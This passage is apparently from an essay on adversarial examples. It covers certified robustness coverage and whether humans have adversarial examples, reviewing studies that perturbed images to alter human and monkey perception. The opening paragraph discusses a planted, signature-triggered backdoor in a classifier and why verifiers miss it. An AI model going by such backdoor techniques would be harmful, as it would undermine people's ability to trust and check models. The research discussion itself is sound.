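The two kinds of certificate treat rare errors differently. Suppose a model has a planted backdoor that only a valid digital signature in the image can trigger. To produce an image that triggers the backdoor, a verifier would have to forge a signature, so it will almost certainly run out of time. Smoothing doesn't have to find the trigger, because the noise destroys the signature in practically every copy, and the votes from those copies decide the label.

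### How much of the input space the proofs cover

A proof for one CIFAR-10 photograph with a budget of 8/255 covers up to 10^3,780 images. If a verifier certified all 10,000 test photographs, the proofs would together cover up to 10^3,784 of the 10^7,398 possible images. That is up to 10^3,780 times as many images as the test set contains, but still a negligible fraction of the input space, about 10^−3,614.

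The 10,000 proofs will almost never apply to a new photograph. To fall inside one of the certified regions, the photograph would have to be nearly a duplicate of a test photograph, matching it to within eight brightness steps in each of its 3,072 values.

The share of test images that the verifier certifies can be used to estimate the share it would certify among new photographs, like any other result from a sample. In the third row of the table, the verifier certified 3,549 of 10,000 test images. If those images are a random sample, then at 95% confidence the verifier would certify between 34.6% and 36.4% of all photographs from the same source.

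A proof gives certainty about each sampled photograph, so it is equivalent to a failed search with a power of 1. If a verifier certifies all 10,000 test photographs, at most 0.03% of new ones have an error within the budget, compared with up to 30% after the failed attack with a power of 0.001. Lowering the 0.03% bound would require certifying more photographs.

Someone who needs to check a particular new photograph can run the verifier on it. That shows whether a small change could alter the label, but not whether the label is right. The network in the third row mislabels 43% of unaltered test photographs, and it may give some of them the same wrong label for every change within the budget.

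### Coverage by neurons or by expected use

The covered share of the input space is always close to zero, so researchers have looked for more informative measures. One is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. It is the equivalent of a common measure in programming, the share of a program's lines that its tests run.

A few images can be enough for high neuron coverage. If each neuron is active on a random half of all images, ten images will activate 99.9% of the neurons. But 300 neurons can be on or off in about 10^90 combinations, and ten images produce at most ten of them. A network's errors depend on these combinations, so full coverage gives little reason to expect that few errors remain.

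Raising neuron coverage can make tests worse. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing attacks to favour images that activate a wider range of neurons. As coverage rose, the resulting tests exposed fewer errors, the images looked less natural, and the networks' answers were more skewed towards certain labels.

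Zhao and colleagues (2021) propose weighting regions by how often they will matter, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. They divide the input space into cells small enough that every image in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate the probability that an image from ordinary use falls into it and the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong. The overall error rate is

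the sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × share of errors in the cell)

For example, if 90% of the images encountered in use fall in cells with an error share of 0.1% and 10% fall in cells with an error share of 2%, the overall error rate is 0.29%. Cells full of static add little to this rate because few of those images fall in them.

This method measures the right thing, but there are far too many cells. If each cell is as wide as the neighbourhood of a photograph at 8/255, a 32×32 colour image has about 10^3,618 cells, and 10,000 photographs fall into at most 10,000 of them. The probabilities of the rest have to come from a model of which images are likely, and any mistake in the model carries over to the estimated error rate. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on simplified cases and name the lack of correctly labelled data and the difficulty of scaling up as open problems.

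A random test set of photographs already samples cells roughly in proportion to how often they occur in use, so running a verifier or a strong attack around each test photograph is a workable approximation to this method.

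## The claim that people have no adversarial examples

A verifier can prove that a network makes no errors in a region because it can read every number inside the network. Nobody can read a brain that way, so the claim that people have no adversarial examples needs other evidence.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, make an unusually precise version of this claim. They got ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to label a photograph of bananas a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile by changing each colour value by at most 1% of the full brightness range. They believe that no change this small could make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile, and they call this the crocodile conjecture.

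On the 256-level brightness scale, 1% is 2.55 steps, so each value in an ordinary image file can change by at most two steps in either direction. A 224×224 photograph can therefore be changed into up to 5^150,528, or about 10^105,215, different images. According to the conjecture, people would not mistake any of them for a crocodile.

### What would count as an adversarial example for people

Wichmann and Geirhos use the same definition of an adversarial example that researchers use for networks. A change within the budget must make the observer mislabel an image they had labelled correctly. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance. For the bananas, the budget is an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and the target label is "crocodile".

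They exclude three kinds of image that other writers have called adversarial. Hard images are unaltered pictures that observers often get wrong. Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, have more than one reasonable label. Visual illusions depend on a particular arrangement, such as the notched discs that make people see a triangle that isn't there. None of these gives an attacker a way to alter an arbitrary photograph so that people mislabel it, and that ability is what makes adversarial examples such a problem for networks.

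They state the conjecture in two ways, and the first is stronger. "No adversarial examples for humans" means that no image has an error within the budget. In closing, they claim only that people have no adversarial examples that can turn *any* image into *any* other category. That could be true even if a tenth of all photographs had an error within the budget. One success with the bananas would refute the first version. It would also be evidence against the second, since nobody chose the bananas for being easy to alter, but it wouldn't refute it.

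Wichmann and Geirhos admit that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown, though they think it "exceedingly unlikely" that such examples exist. They describe an experiment that could prove them wrong. People would see the altered bananas at the centre of their gaze for at least 100–200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Wichmann and Geirhos don't specify how many people would have to choose "crocodile". A threshold is needed because people sometimes press the wrong button. If they do so on 1% of trials, 10,000 trials will produce about 100 "crocodile" responses even with the original photograph.

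### The argument from shape

The main argument for the conjecture has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People rely heavily on shape to recognise objects.
2. A tiny change to each pixel can't significantly alter an object's shape or boundaries.
3. Therefore, a tiny change can't make people see a different object.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Geirhos and other colleagues had made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People who saw them for 200 milliseconds almost always went by the shape and answered "cat" in this example. Networks trained on ImageNet favoured the surface, with a texture bias of 57.1–82.8% depending on the network's design.

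The second premise is true of the outlines that someone could measure in the picture. But the brain has to work out outlines from the light that reaches the eye, and the conclusion follows only if it works out nearly the same shape whenever two pictures are nearly the same. This third premise is unstated, and it is close to what the conjecture is supposed to establish. A network that classified objects purely by shape could still get the shape wrong.

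Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues from evolution instead, saying that human vision has given up a little accuracy over "a very tiny sliver of visual space" in return for extreme robustness. Borji adds that illusions take skill and effort to create, while a single gradient step is often enough to fool a network.

Neither point shows that human errors are far from ordinary images. The sphere experiment showed that errors can fill a tiny fraction of the input space and still lie close to most of it. Training barely penalised the sphere networks for errors that almost never came up, and natural selection has the same limitation, since an animal isn't harmed by a tendency to misjudge images it never sees. Camouflage is a partial exception, because prey and predators evolve against each other's eyes. But it has to work at many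 distances and angles, so it isn't much like a faint change to one fixed picture. As for effort, the single step works because the attacker has the network's gradient, and nobody making an illusion has a person's gradient.

The reasoning of Ford and colleagues about errors in noise also counts against the conjecture, because it applies to any classifier, human or machine, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. If a person mislabels 1% of a photograph's noisy copies at the noise level used earlier, at least half of the copies are within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error. The crocodile budget allows a 224×224 picture to move by an L2 distance of up to 3.9, although the shortest route to an error might exceed the budget's limit of 1% for some pixels.

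This doesn't refute the conjecture, because it shows that errors lie close to the noisy copies, and the clean photograph may be much further from them. Wichmann and Geirhos could also reply that a noisy picture people sometimes get wrong is simply a hard image.

### Access to brains and to networks

Wichmann and Geirhos explain that the usual attacks don't work on people because human perception is "stochastic, sequence dependent" and provides no gradients. The same person may answer differently when shown the same picture again, and the answer may depend on the pictures that came before.

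A search takes far longer without gradients. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), an attack that used the gradient fooled an ImageNet network on 99.9% of photographs, with an average of 20 queries per photograph. The attacks without gradients could use up to 10,000. The perturbation budget was 0.05, five times that of the conjecture.

An experimenter who shows pictures to a person usually learns even less, just the label the person chose. Attacks on networks can work with labels alone. They start from an image that already has the wrong label, such as a crocodile, and move it towards the bananas until the label is about to change. They then try small changes to find which way the boundary runs, and follow it to a point closer to the bananas. According to *SurFree* (2020), one of the first such attacks needed about a million queries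 per image. Later ones needed tens of thousands and then a few thousand, but no paper had yet reported an attack that needed fewer than a thousand on ImageNet. The number has probably fallen since, as *ADBA* (2024) reports a high success rate with "a small number of queries".

Experiments on people are small by comparison. Reznik and colleagues collected 10,080 judgments. Their participants each completed 203 trials in about 20 minutes and earned $12 an hour. At that rate, a million answers would take about 1,640 hours and cost about $20,000, so cost alone doesn't rule out a longer search.

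The variation in people's answers is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a small change raises the share of "crocodile" answers from 50% to 52%. An experimenter needs about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this, whereas one query is enough to get a network's label. A thousand such comparisons would take about five million answers. These would have to come from many people, because someone who has seen hundreds of altered images of bananas is no longer a typical observer, and different people may have different weaknesses. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) included people in an attack that used no gradients, but the attack targeted a network, and the people judged how similar the images looked.

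Researchers have therefore mostly made images that fool networks and then shown those images to people. If people and networks have different weaknesses, this method is very unlikely to find people's errors, however well it works on networks. Later experiments used robust networks to guide the search, because researchers hoped these networks would be closer to human vision.

Wichmann and Geirhos criticise researchers who fail to train a few networks on a task and conclude that no network could learn it, since such failures "can never serve as a proof of nonexistence". Failed attempts to fool people can't prove that people have no adversarial examples either. Yet Wichmann and Geirhos list human adversarial vulnerability among the "myths" of their field, and infer important differences between human and machine vision from the fact that only networks are known to be vulnerable, even though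 what researchers know depends on where they have been able to search.

Randomized smoothing can give one kind of guarantee for people, because it needs only their answers. On a 32×32 picture, changing every value by 1% gives an L2 distance of 0.55. Suppose a person sees about 520 copies of such a picture with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and calls every one a banana. Then, at 99.9% confidence, no change of up to 1% per value can stop "banana" from being that person's most common answer to noisy copies. This assumes that the way the person answers doesn't drift during the test, and that anyone can recognise a banana through so much noise. The guarantee doesn't cover the person's answer to the clean picture. For a 224×224 picture, the distance is 3.9, and no feasible number of answers would be enough at the same noise level.

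### Everyday experience as evidence

The conjecture may seem so plausible because people look at bananas all the time without seeing crocodiles. By the estimate given earlier, everyone who has ever lived has seen about 4 × 10^20 images between them. If those images were independent draws and people noticed every error, never finding an error of this kind would put the rate below one in 10^20. The real bound is weaker, because successive glances at a kitchen are nearly the same image and people who misidentify something often never find out. But even a bound a trillion times weaker would make these errors extremely improbable in ordinary use.

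Everyday experience provides much less evidence about whether such errors lie close to ordinary images. Suppose a person's answer depends equally on all 150,528 values of a picture, and the person makes an error whenever a change has at least a tenth of the effect of the worst change within the budget. If each value randomly moves up or down by the full budget, the probability of an error is about one in 10^329. Film grain, dust and faulty screens would never have produced such an error in human history.

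People would therefore have the same everyday experience whether or not they had this weakness, so the experience is no evidence against it. It does show that faint random changes rarely cause errors, but the same is true of many networks that a deliberate change can easily fool.

Painters, magicians and camouflage designers have also deliberately looked for ways to deceive the eye for centuries, and they have found many illusions. However, they couldn't control every point of a picture to within 1%, so their failure to make a picture of bananas look like a crocodile is weak evidence about changes that small.

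### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes designed for networks affect people who only glimpse the image. They designed each change to fool ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to fool other observers. They also blurred the networks' input as the eye blurs whatever is away from the centre of gaze. In most conditions, the changes were as large as 32 brightness steps, which people could see.

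Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns, and then chose between two labels. The pairs were cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people labeled only about 75% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same changes upside down before adding them to the pictures. The upside-down changes added the same amount of noise but changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more errors with the upright changes than with the upside-down ones. When Veerabadran and colleagues republished the experiment, they reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

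In another condition, the changes were up to 40 steps and neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the target more than half the time. The changes therefore pushed people towards a particular label as well as making the pictures harder to recognise.

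This is good evidence that the changes carry some meaning for people, but it doesn't test the crocodile conjecture. The changes were more than twelve times as large as the conjecture allows, the viewing time was too short, the pictures extended well beyond the centre of gaze, and the classes resembled each other. Elsayed and colleagues chose changes that people could see because, by their definition, an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake. Borji objects that the result is less surprising if the changes are visible.

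The altered pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may use its feedback connections to correct early mistakes, which would make people more robust than networks. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different changes from the ones that fool networks without such connections. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first supports the conjecture.

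Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright changes and 8.9% with the inverted ones. They accept that changes this large may simply cover parts of the picture that people need.

### Guessing what a network saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people can predict how a network will mislabel an image. In most of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers. About 1,800 people took part online. Many of the images were fooling images, which contain no real object. The others included altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch and 3D objects with altered surfaces.

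Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people matched the network on average.

| Task | People who beat guessing | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
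| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Network's label among 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| One of eight pictures of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures look so different because a person can beat guessing by a small margin. In the tasks with 48 labels, two matches in 48 pictures were enough to beat guessing, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants would pass this test if they were blindfolded. None of the 335 participants in these two tasks matched the network on half of the pictures.

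Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, people chose among four labels for each fooling image. When the three wrong labels were random, people matched the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture's colours or curves, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People did no better than chance on new pictures of static that networks labelled confidently. These results suggest that people had mostly made educated guesses from simple features.

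None of this tests the conjecture either, because guessing a machine's answer is different from making the same mistake, and most of the pictures weren't slightly altered photographs. The low agreement that Dujmović and colleagues found isn't evidence for the conjecture, because people could have their own adversarial examples, unrelated to those of networks.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, but they suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye rather than the way people recognise objects. If so, the conjecture could be true even if shape has little to do with it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) shows how close the conjecture's budget is to those limits. In its survey, 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly with changes of one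 or two steps, but noticed most changes of four steps and over 80% of changes of eight.

### Two nearly identical omelettes

Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. In their main experiments, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, both might show an omelette, one altered so that networks label it a cat and the other so that they label it a truck. The question was "Which image looks more cat-like?" In other blocks of trials, people had to pick the more truck-like picture, so a general preference for one of the pictures couldn't explain the results.

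With changes of two steps, the 389 participants in this experiment chose the picture that matched the question 52% of the time, the rate expected if they followed the hidden signal on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest. A network that hadn't been used to make the changes chose the matching picture 85.3% of the time. The human effect is small but unlikely to be luck. Two further experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found a reliable effect at two steps, and the effect grew with the size of the change.

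*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. So the eye passes on some of the information in changes this faint, and its limits can't be the whole reason people don't see crocodiles. Brain scans may eventually show what happens to that information. Veerabadran and colleagues cite *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) for evidence that early visual areas respond differently to adversarial changes and to random noise. But *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) described the effects of targeted noise on brain responses as unknown.

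The two-step changes are within the conjecture's budget, and people had enough time to look, but someone who finds one omelette slightly more cat-like than another hasn't mistaken it for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues also had people classify single altered pictures, which is closer to the test that Wichmann and Geirhos describe. People made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps, more than six times the conjecture's budget.

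That is the most direct support for the conjecture among these studies, but the changes were designed to fool networks, so the 52% is likewise only a minimum for what a two-step change can do to people. These experiments can't show whether a change designed for human vision would have a much larger effect or only a slightly larger one.

Veerabadran and colleagues made 16-step changes with two types of network and asked 396 people which altered picture looked more like the target. People tended to choose pictures altered with the type that relies somewhat more on shape. Those changes contained more edges, and the greater the difference in edges between two pictures, the more likely people were to choose the one with more edges. Faint changes can therefore influence people through shape, the feature that is supposed to protect them, at least when the changes are larger than the conjecture allows.

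## Experiments that searched human perception for errors

Standard networks seem not very useful for finding people's errors. The changes that fool them usually look like faint noise, while the changes that fool robust networks often look like parts of objects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) therefore used robust networks to look for changes that would alter what people see.

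### Robust networks as guides

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50: a standard network and three robust ones, trained on L2 changes of up to 1, 3 and 10. Starting from a photograph, they used projected gradient descent to search for the change, within a size limit, that most reduced the network's score for the correct category. In other runs, they used it to raise the score for a different category they had chosen. Neither kind of search used human responses.

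The photographs showed animals in nine categories: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. Each of the 119 participants saw a picture at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, then clicked one of nine category buttons, with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each participant clicked at random, and corrected for it.

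With unaltered photographs, 11.6% of answers were wrong. Random changes with an L2 length of up to 30 raised this only to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. When the changes were generated using the robust network with a training budget of 3, about 90% of answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size generated using the standard network had little effect. Because random changes have so little effect, researchers had presumed that changes of this size don't affect what people see.

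When the researchers picked the new category in advance, people chose it about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the nine categories would give 11%, but unaltered photographs are a fairer baseline. People answered wrongly on 11.6% of those, so if the errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, people would choose any particular one about 1.5% of the time. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no visible effect on people's answers.

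The random changes had almost no chance of finding this weakness, because a change of length 30 typically moves the picture only about 0.08 in any particular direction. If a person's answer changes once the picture has moved 15 in one direction, a random change of length 30 would move it that far in that direction far less than once in 10^9,000 attempts.

The effect also held with longer viewing and other starting images. At a budget of 20, it was about as strong after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200. People chose the target 55% of the time when the starting images were snapshots and pictures from social media, and 70% of the time when they were pure noise, although the pictures made from noise weren't convincing for some categories.

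These results make the earlier failures to fool people seem much less informative. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of 32 brightness steps, an L2 distance of up to 48.7, but raised people's error rate by only a few percentage points. Changes made with the robust network had a far larger effect at an L2 distance of 30. The earlier limit therefore allowed changes that people would respond to, but standard networks were very poor at finding them.

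### Comparing the sizes of the changes

A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130, but large compared with the budgets researchers use for networks. The last column of this table shows how much each value in the picture would change if the whole distance were spread evenly.

| Change to a 224×224 picture | L2 distance | Brightness steps per value |
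|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Every value by 1% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Budget at which people's choice of the target passed 10% | 9 | 6 |
| Main budget of Gaziv and colleagues | 30 | 20 |
| Every value by 32/255 | 48.7 | 32 |
| From one typical photograph to another | 130 | 85 |
| From a black picture to a white one | 388 | 255 |

The result at an L2 budget of 30 doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, which limits changes to 1% per value and so allows an L2 distance of at most 3.9. With the best guide, people first chose the target category more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, so the rate was below 10% at budgets of 3 to 5. The conjecture's limit is also stricter than an L2 budget of 3.9, which would let an attacker change a few values by much more than 1%.

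The weak effect at small budgets gives only limited support to the conjecture, because a network guided the search for changes. To judge how well it did this, Gaziv and colleagues also tested the altered pictures on a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network.

One possible reason is that people's vision is more stable. Another is that the changes suited the second network better than they suited people. If the second reason explains the whole difference, then with a guide that matched people as well as this one matched the second network, people would choose the target more than 10% of the time starting at a distance of about 4.5 instead of 9. That is close to 3.9, but 10% of answers is still far from most people seeing a crocodile.

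There is also no good reason to think that the guide found the changes that affect people most. Reznik and colleagues, whose pictures make robust networks disagree, point out that a change can carry over from a network to people even if the two only partly agree on the boundaries between categories. Gaziv and colleagues likewise treat their results as lower limits on human sensitivity. They don't know whether such a small change exists for every photograph, or how many of the changes work on some people but not others.

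### Whether the people were wrong

Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the category of the original photograph. But a large enough change can turn a picture of a frog into a picture of a bird, and then "bird" is the correct answer.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* that with budgets above 20, anyone can fool people by pasting in a picture of the target object, without using a model of vision. They take this argument from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

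Replacing a whole photograph with another takes a distance of about 130, and the squared distance is proportional to the area replaced. A budget of 30 is therefore enough to paste over roughly 5% of the picture, or a square of 52×52 pixels, which is large enough for a recognisable small dog. A budget of 3.9 allows a square of only about 7×7 pixels.

The robust networks tended to rework what was already in the photograph rather than simply paste in a small animal, and people usually gave one of the new categories instead of the original animal. But if the whole picture now looks like a bird, the objection is stronger. The finding about viewing time also strengthens it. People misled by a glimpse should recover when they can look for longer, but people kept answering "bird", as we would expect if the picture now resembled one.

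*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the correct label has stayed the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the correct label has changed. A classifier can avoid both if no change within the budget alters the correct label. If some changes do alter it, a classifier that never changes its answer within the budget will be wrong about those. A person who called every picture within a distance of 30 from a frog photograph a frog would probably make many such errors.

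Even if the altered pictures should be called birds, the experiment still shows that a boundary between human categories lies within a distance of 30 of most of these photographs. That is less than a quarter of the distance to another typical photograph, and random changes had not revealed a boundary that close. But the experiment can't establish that people make mistakes there at this budget.

### People's answers to images that fooled a network

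The same problem arises with much smaller changes. The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, and then the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 images would be 90.46%.

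This implies that participants were right about roughly 64% of the 2,629 images they saw. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, so the attack made a difference. But the same figures imply that they misread more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the pictures were hard, and the network had mislabelled 632 of them without any attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to label the attacked images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one of the people got it right with high confidence. They called the other 727 images invalid. Most of these showed no clear object. In the remaining 39%, about 280 images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they seem to show an object of the wrong class.

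| Test images | Best network | People (estimated average) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attack is at fault because it produces images that no longer fit their labels. Yet one of their captions describes such images as "showing brittleness in human visual perception". People's answers are consistent with either description, depending on how the correct label is defined. If it is the label the photograph had before the attack, people made errors on these images. But if whatever most people see counts as correct, people as a group can't be wrong, and the claim that they have no adversarial examples becomes true by definition.

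Researchers have to judge people and networks by the same standard, whether that is the original labels or people's own labels. By the original labels, at least 2.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs can be changed by up to 8/255 so that most of these three people accept a particular wrong label. Some of the network's supposed errors are correct answers if people's own labels are the standard. Researchers could avoid this choice by using a task in which a computer can work out the correct answer, such as the one with Kindermans and Staats's curves.

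As Bartoldson and colleagues note, the 90.46% doesn't measure people's robust accuracy, which is how well they would do if someone attacked them. AutoAttack searched for the network's errors, and people saw only the images it found. Small changes to some of the 7,371 images on which the attack failed might still fool a person. The figure also comes from only three labellers, all from the research team, and it may be too low because CIFAR-10 pictures have so few pixels that people have little to go on even before an attack.

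### Neurons that respond to faint changes

Recordings from the brain avoid the question of the correct label, because they measure how much a neuron's response changes. Guo and colleagues worked with a macaque monkey and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Each of their 21 recording sites picked up the activity of one or more neurons. To search for the most effective changes, they repeated these steps over six days:

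1. Use a robust network to predict how each site will respond to a picture.
2. Follow the network's gradient to find the small change that should alter a site's response most.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and record the responses.
4. Retrain the network on the recordings, then repeat with new pictures.

Unlike the experiments on people, this search adapted to the observer's responses. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of a change with an L2 length of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. Random noise and blends with other photographs had much weaker effects. Guo and colleagues think this is why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

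The 21 sites in the monkey were about ten times less sensitive than comparable units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than those in two robust networks. The true difference from the robust networks may be larger, because the researchers could follow the networks' gradients exactly but the monkey's only approximately. All the sites were sensitive, and the three they examined picture by picture responded to small changes to most photographs.

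These neurons usually respond more to some categories than to others. A change of about 2.5 to 4, depending on the site, was enough to make a picture from the site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. With a change of 10, the altered pictures produced an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category, even though they usually didn't look like that category.

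People could hardly see the smallest of these changes. In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. When the pictures differed only by a change with an L2 length of 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Neurons in the monkey's brain are therefore sensitive to changes about as small as the crocodile conjecture allows. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why vision still seems stable. Vision may be less stable than it seems, which an equally thorough search of people's answers would reveal. Or the brain may correct the disturbance by combining the responses of many neurons.

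The second explanation is plausible because a change that strongly affects one site needn't affect the others. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) searched for such changes in three monkeys, usually with about ten sites at a time. At one site, the original photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, and the altered ones produced an average of 514. When tests targeted chosen combinations of sites, the intended effect was about two and a half times as large as the unintended one. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

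Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of this brain area may go with the same visual experience. They didn't test what the monkeys perceived, and they recorded from about ten sites in an area with roughly ten million neurons. A change in the activity of most of those neurons together could have a very different effect on perception.

Their experiment also gives some idea of how much an imperfect guide weakens a search. The network predicted stronger and more selective effects than the monkeys showed. The researchers then replaced the monkey with units from the same network, so the guide was already the right type of model and only had to learn which units it was predicting. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet contains, the changes were about five times less selective than predicted. The guides in the 2023 experiment on people hadn't learned from any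 human answers, so they may have missed many errors.

Robust networks are still better guides than standard ones. A conference abstract, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compares a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. The two networks predicted a monkey's neural responses to ordinary photographs almost equally well, but only pictures made with the robust network controlled those responses precisely. Accuracy in predicting responses to ordinary photographs therefore did not indicate how well a network could guide a search.

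For humans, the evidence from brain scans is indirect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* used existing scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs. The researchers fitted network-based models to these scans, then looked for small changes to the photographs that would alter the models' predictions. They didn't scan anyone looking at the altered photographs. Changes with an L2 length of 5 greatly altered the predictions of models built on standard networks, but this shows a weakness in the models, which the brain may not share.

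With robust networks, the necessary changes were larger and easier to interpret. Changes meant to increase the response of an area that specialises in faces made the pictures look more like faces. These are predictions about how the area would respond, and the researchers say new experiments need to test them.

### Searching ordinary words for illusions

The 90% in the experiment on animal photographs is a share of answers pooled across photographs and people. The figure would be the same if nine in ten photographs fooled everyone or if every photograph fooled nine in ten people. Researchers would have to test people the way they test networks, by searching around each input in a random sample, to find out how many ordinary inputs have an error nearby.

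Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, searched for errors in how people hear spoken words. They used the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. If the sound is "baa" but the lips form "vaa", many people hear "vaa" or "gaa". Psychologists have known about the effect for decades, but mostly from a few well-chosen syllables, which don't show how many words it works on.

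Guan and Valiant first tested which speech sounds were susceptible when one speaker mouthed a different sound. They then drew 200 different words from the 10,000 most common in a large collection of novels, with frequent words more likely to be picked. Of these, 147 contained a susceptible sound. They combined the unchanged recording of each of these 147 words with a video of the speaker mouthing a slightly different word.

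Twenty new participants watched the videos for half of the words and only listened to the other half. They wrote down what they heard and could play each clip up to three times. They got 10.0% of the words wrong with sound alone and 24.8% wrong with the misleading video. If the 53 words that Guan and Valiant didn't try are counted as unaffected, the average increase over all 200 words is still about 11 percentage points.

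For 17% of the 200 words, the error rate rose by more than 30%. The margin of error is about five percentage points when this is used as an estimate for other words drawn in the same way. The figure for each word is less certain, because only about ten people watched it and ten listened to it, so chance will have pushed some words over the threshold. But Guan and Valiant tried only one video per word, and a longer search might have found illusions for more of them.

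The susceptible sounds in a word, and their positions, also helped predict how well the illusion would work. The average increase was 4 percentage points among words for which Guan and Valiant predicted an increase of less than 10 points, and 50 points among those for which they predicted more than 30. With predictions this good, researchers could estimate the share of susceptible words in a whole language without making a video for each word.

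The illusion also worked on whole sentences, which give listeners more context. Guan and Valiant drew short sentences at random from the novel *Little Women* and made videos for about 30 that they expected to be susceptible. They showed these to 1,306 people online, who could watch each clip only once. They excluded 112 people who hadn't followed the instructions. The error rate was 13.4% with the original videos and 32.8% with the misleading ones. Some people heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates".

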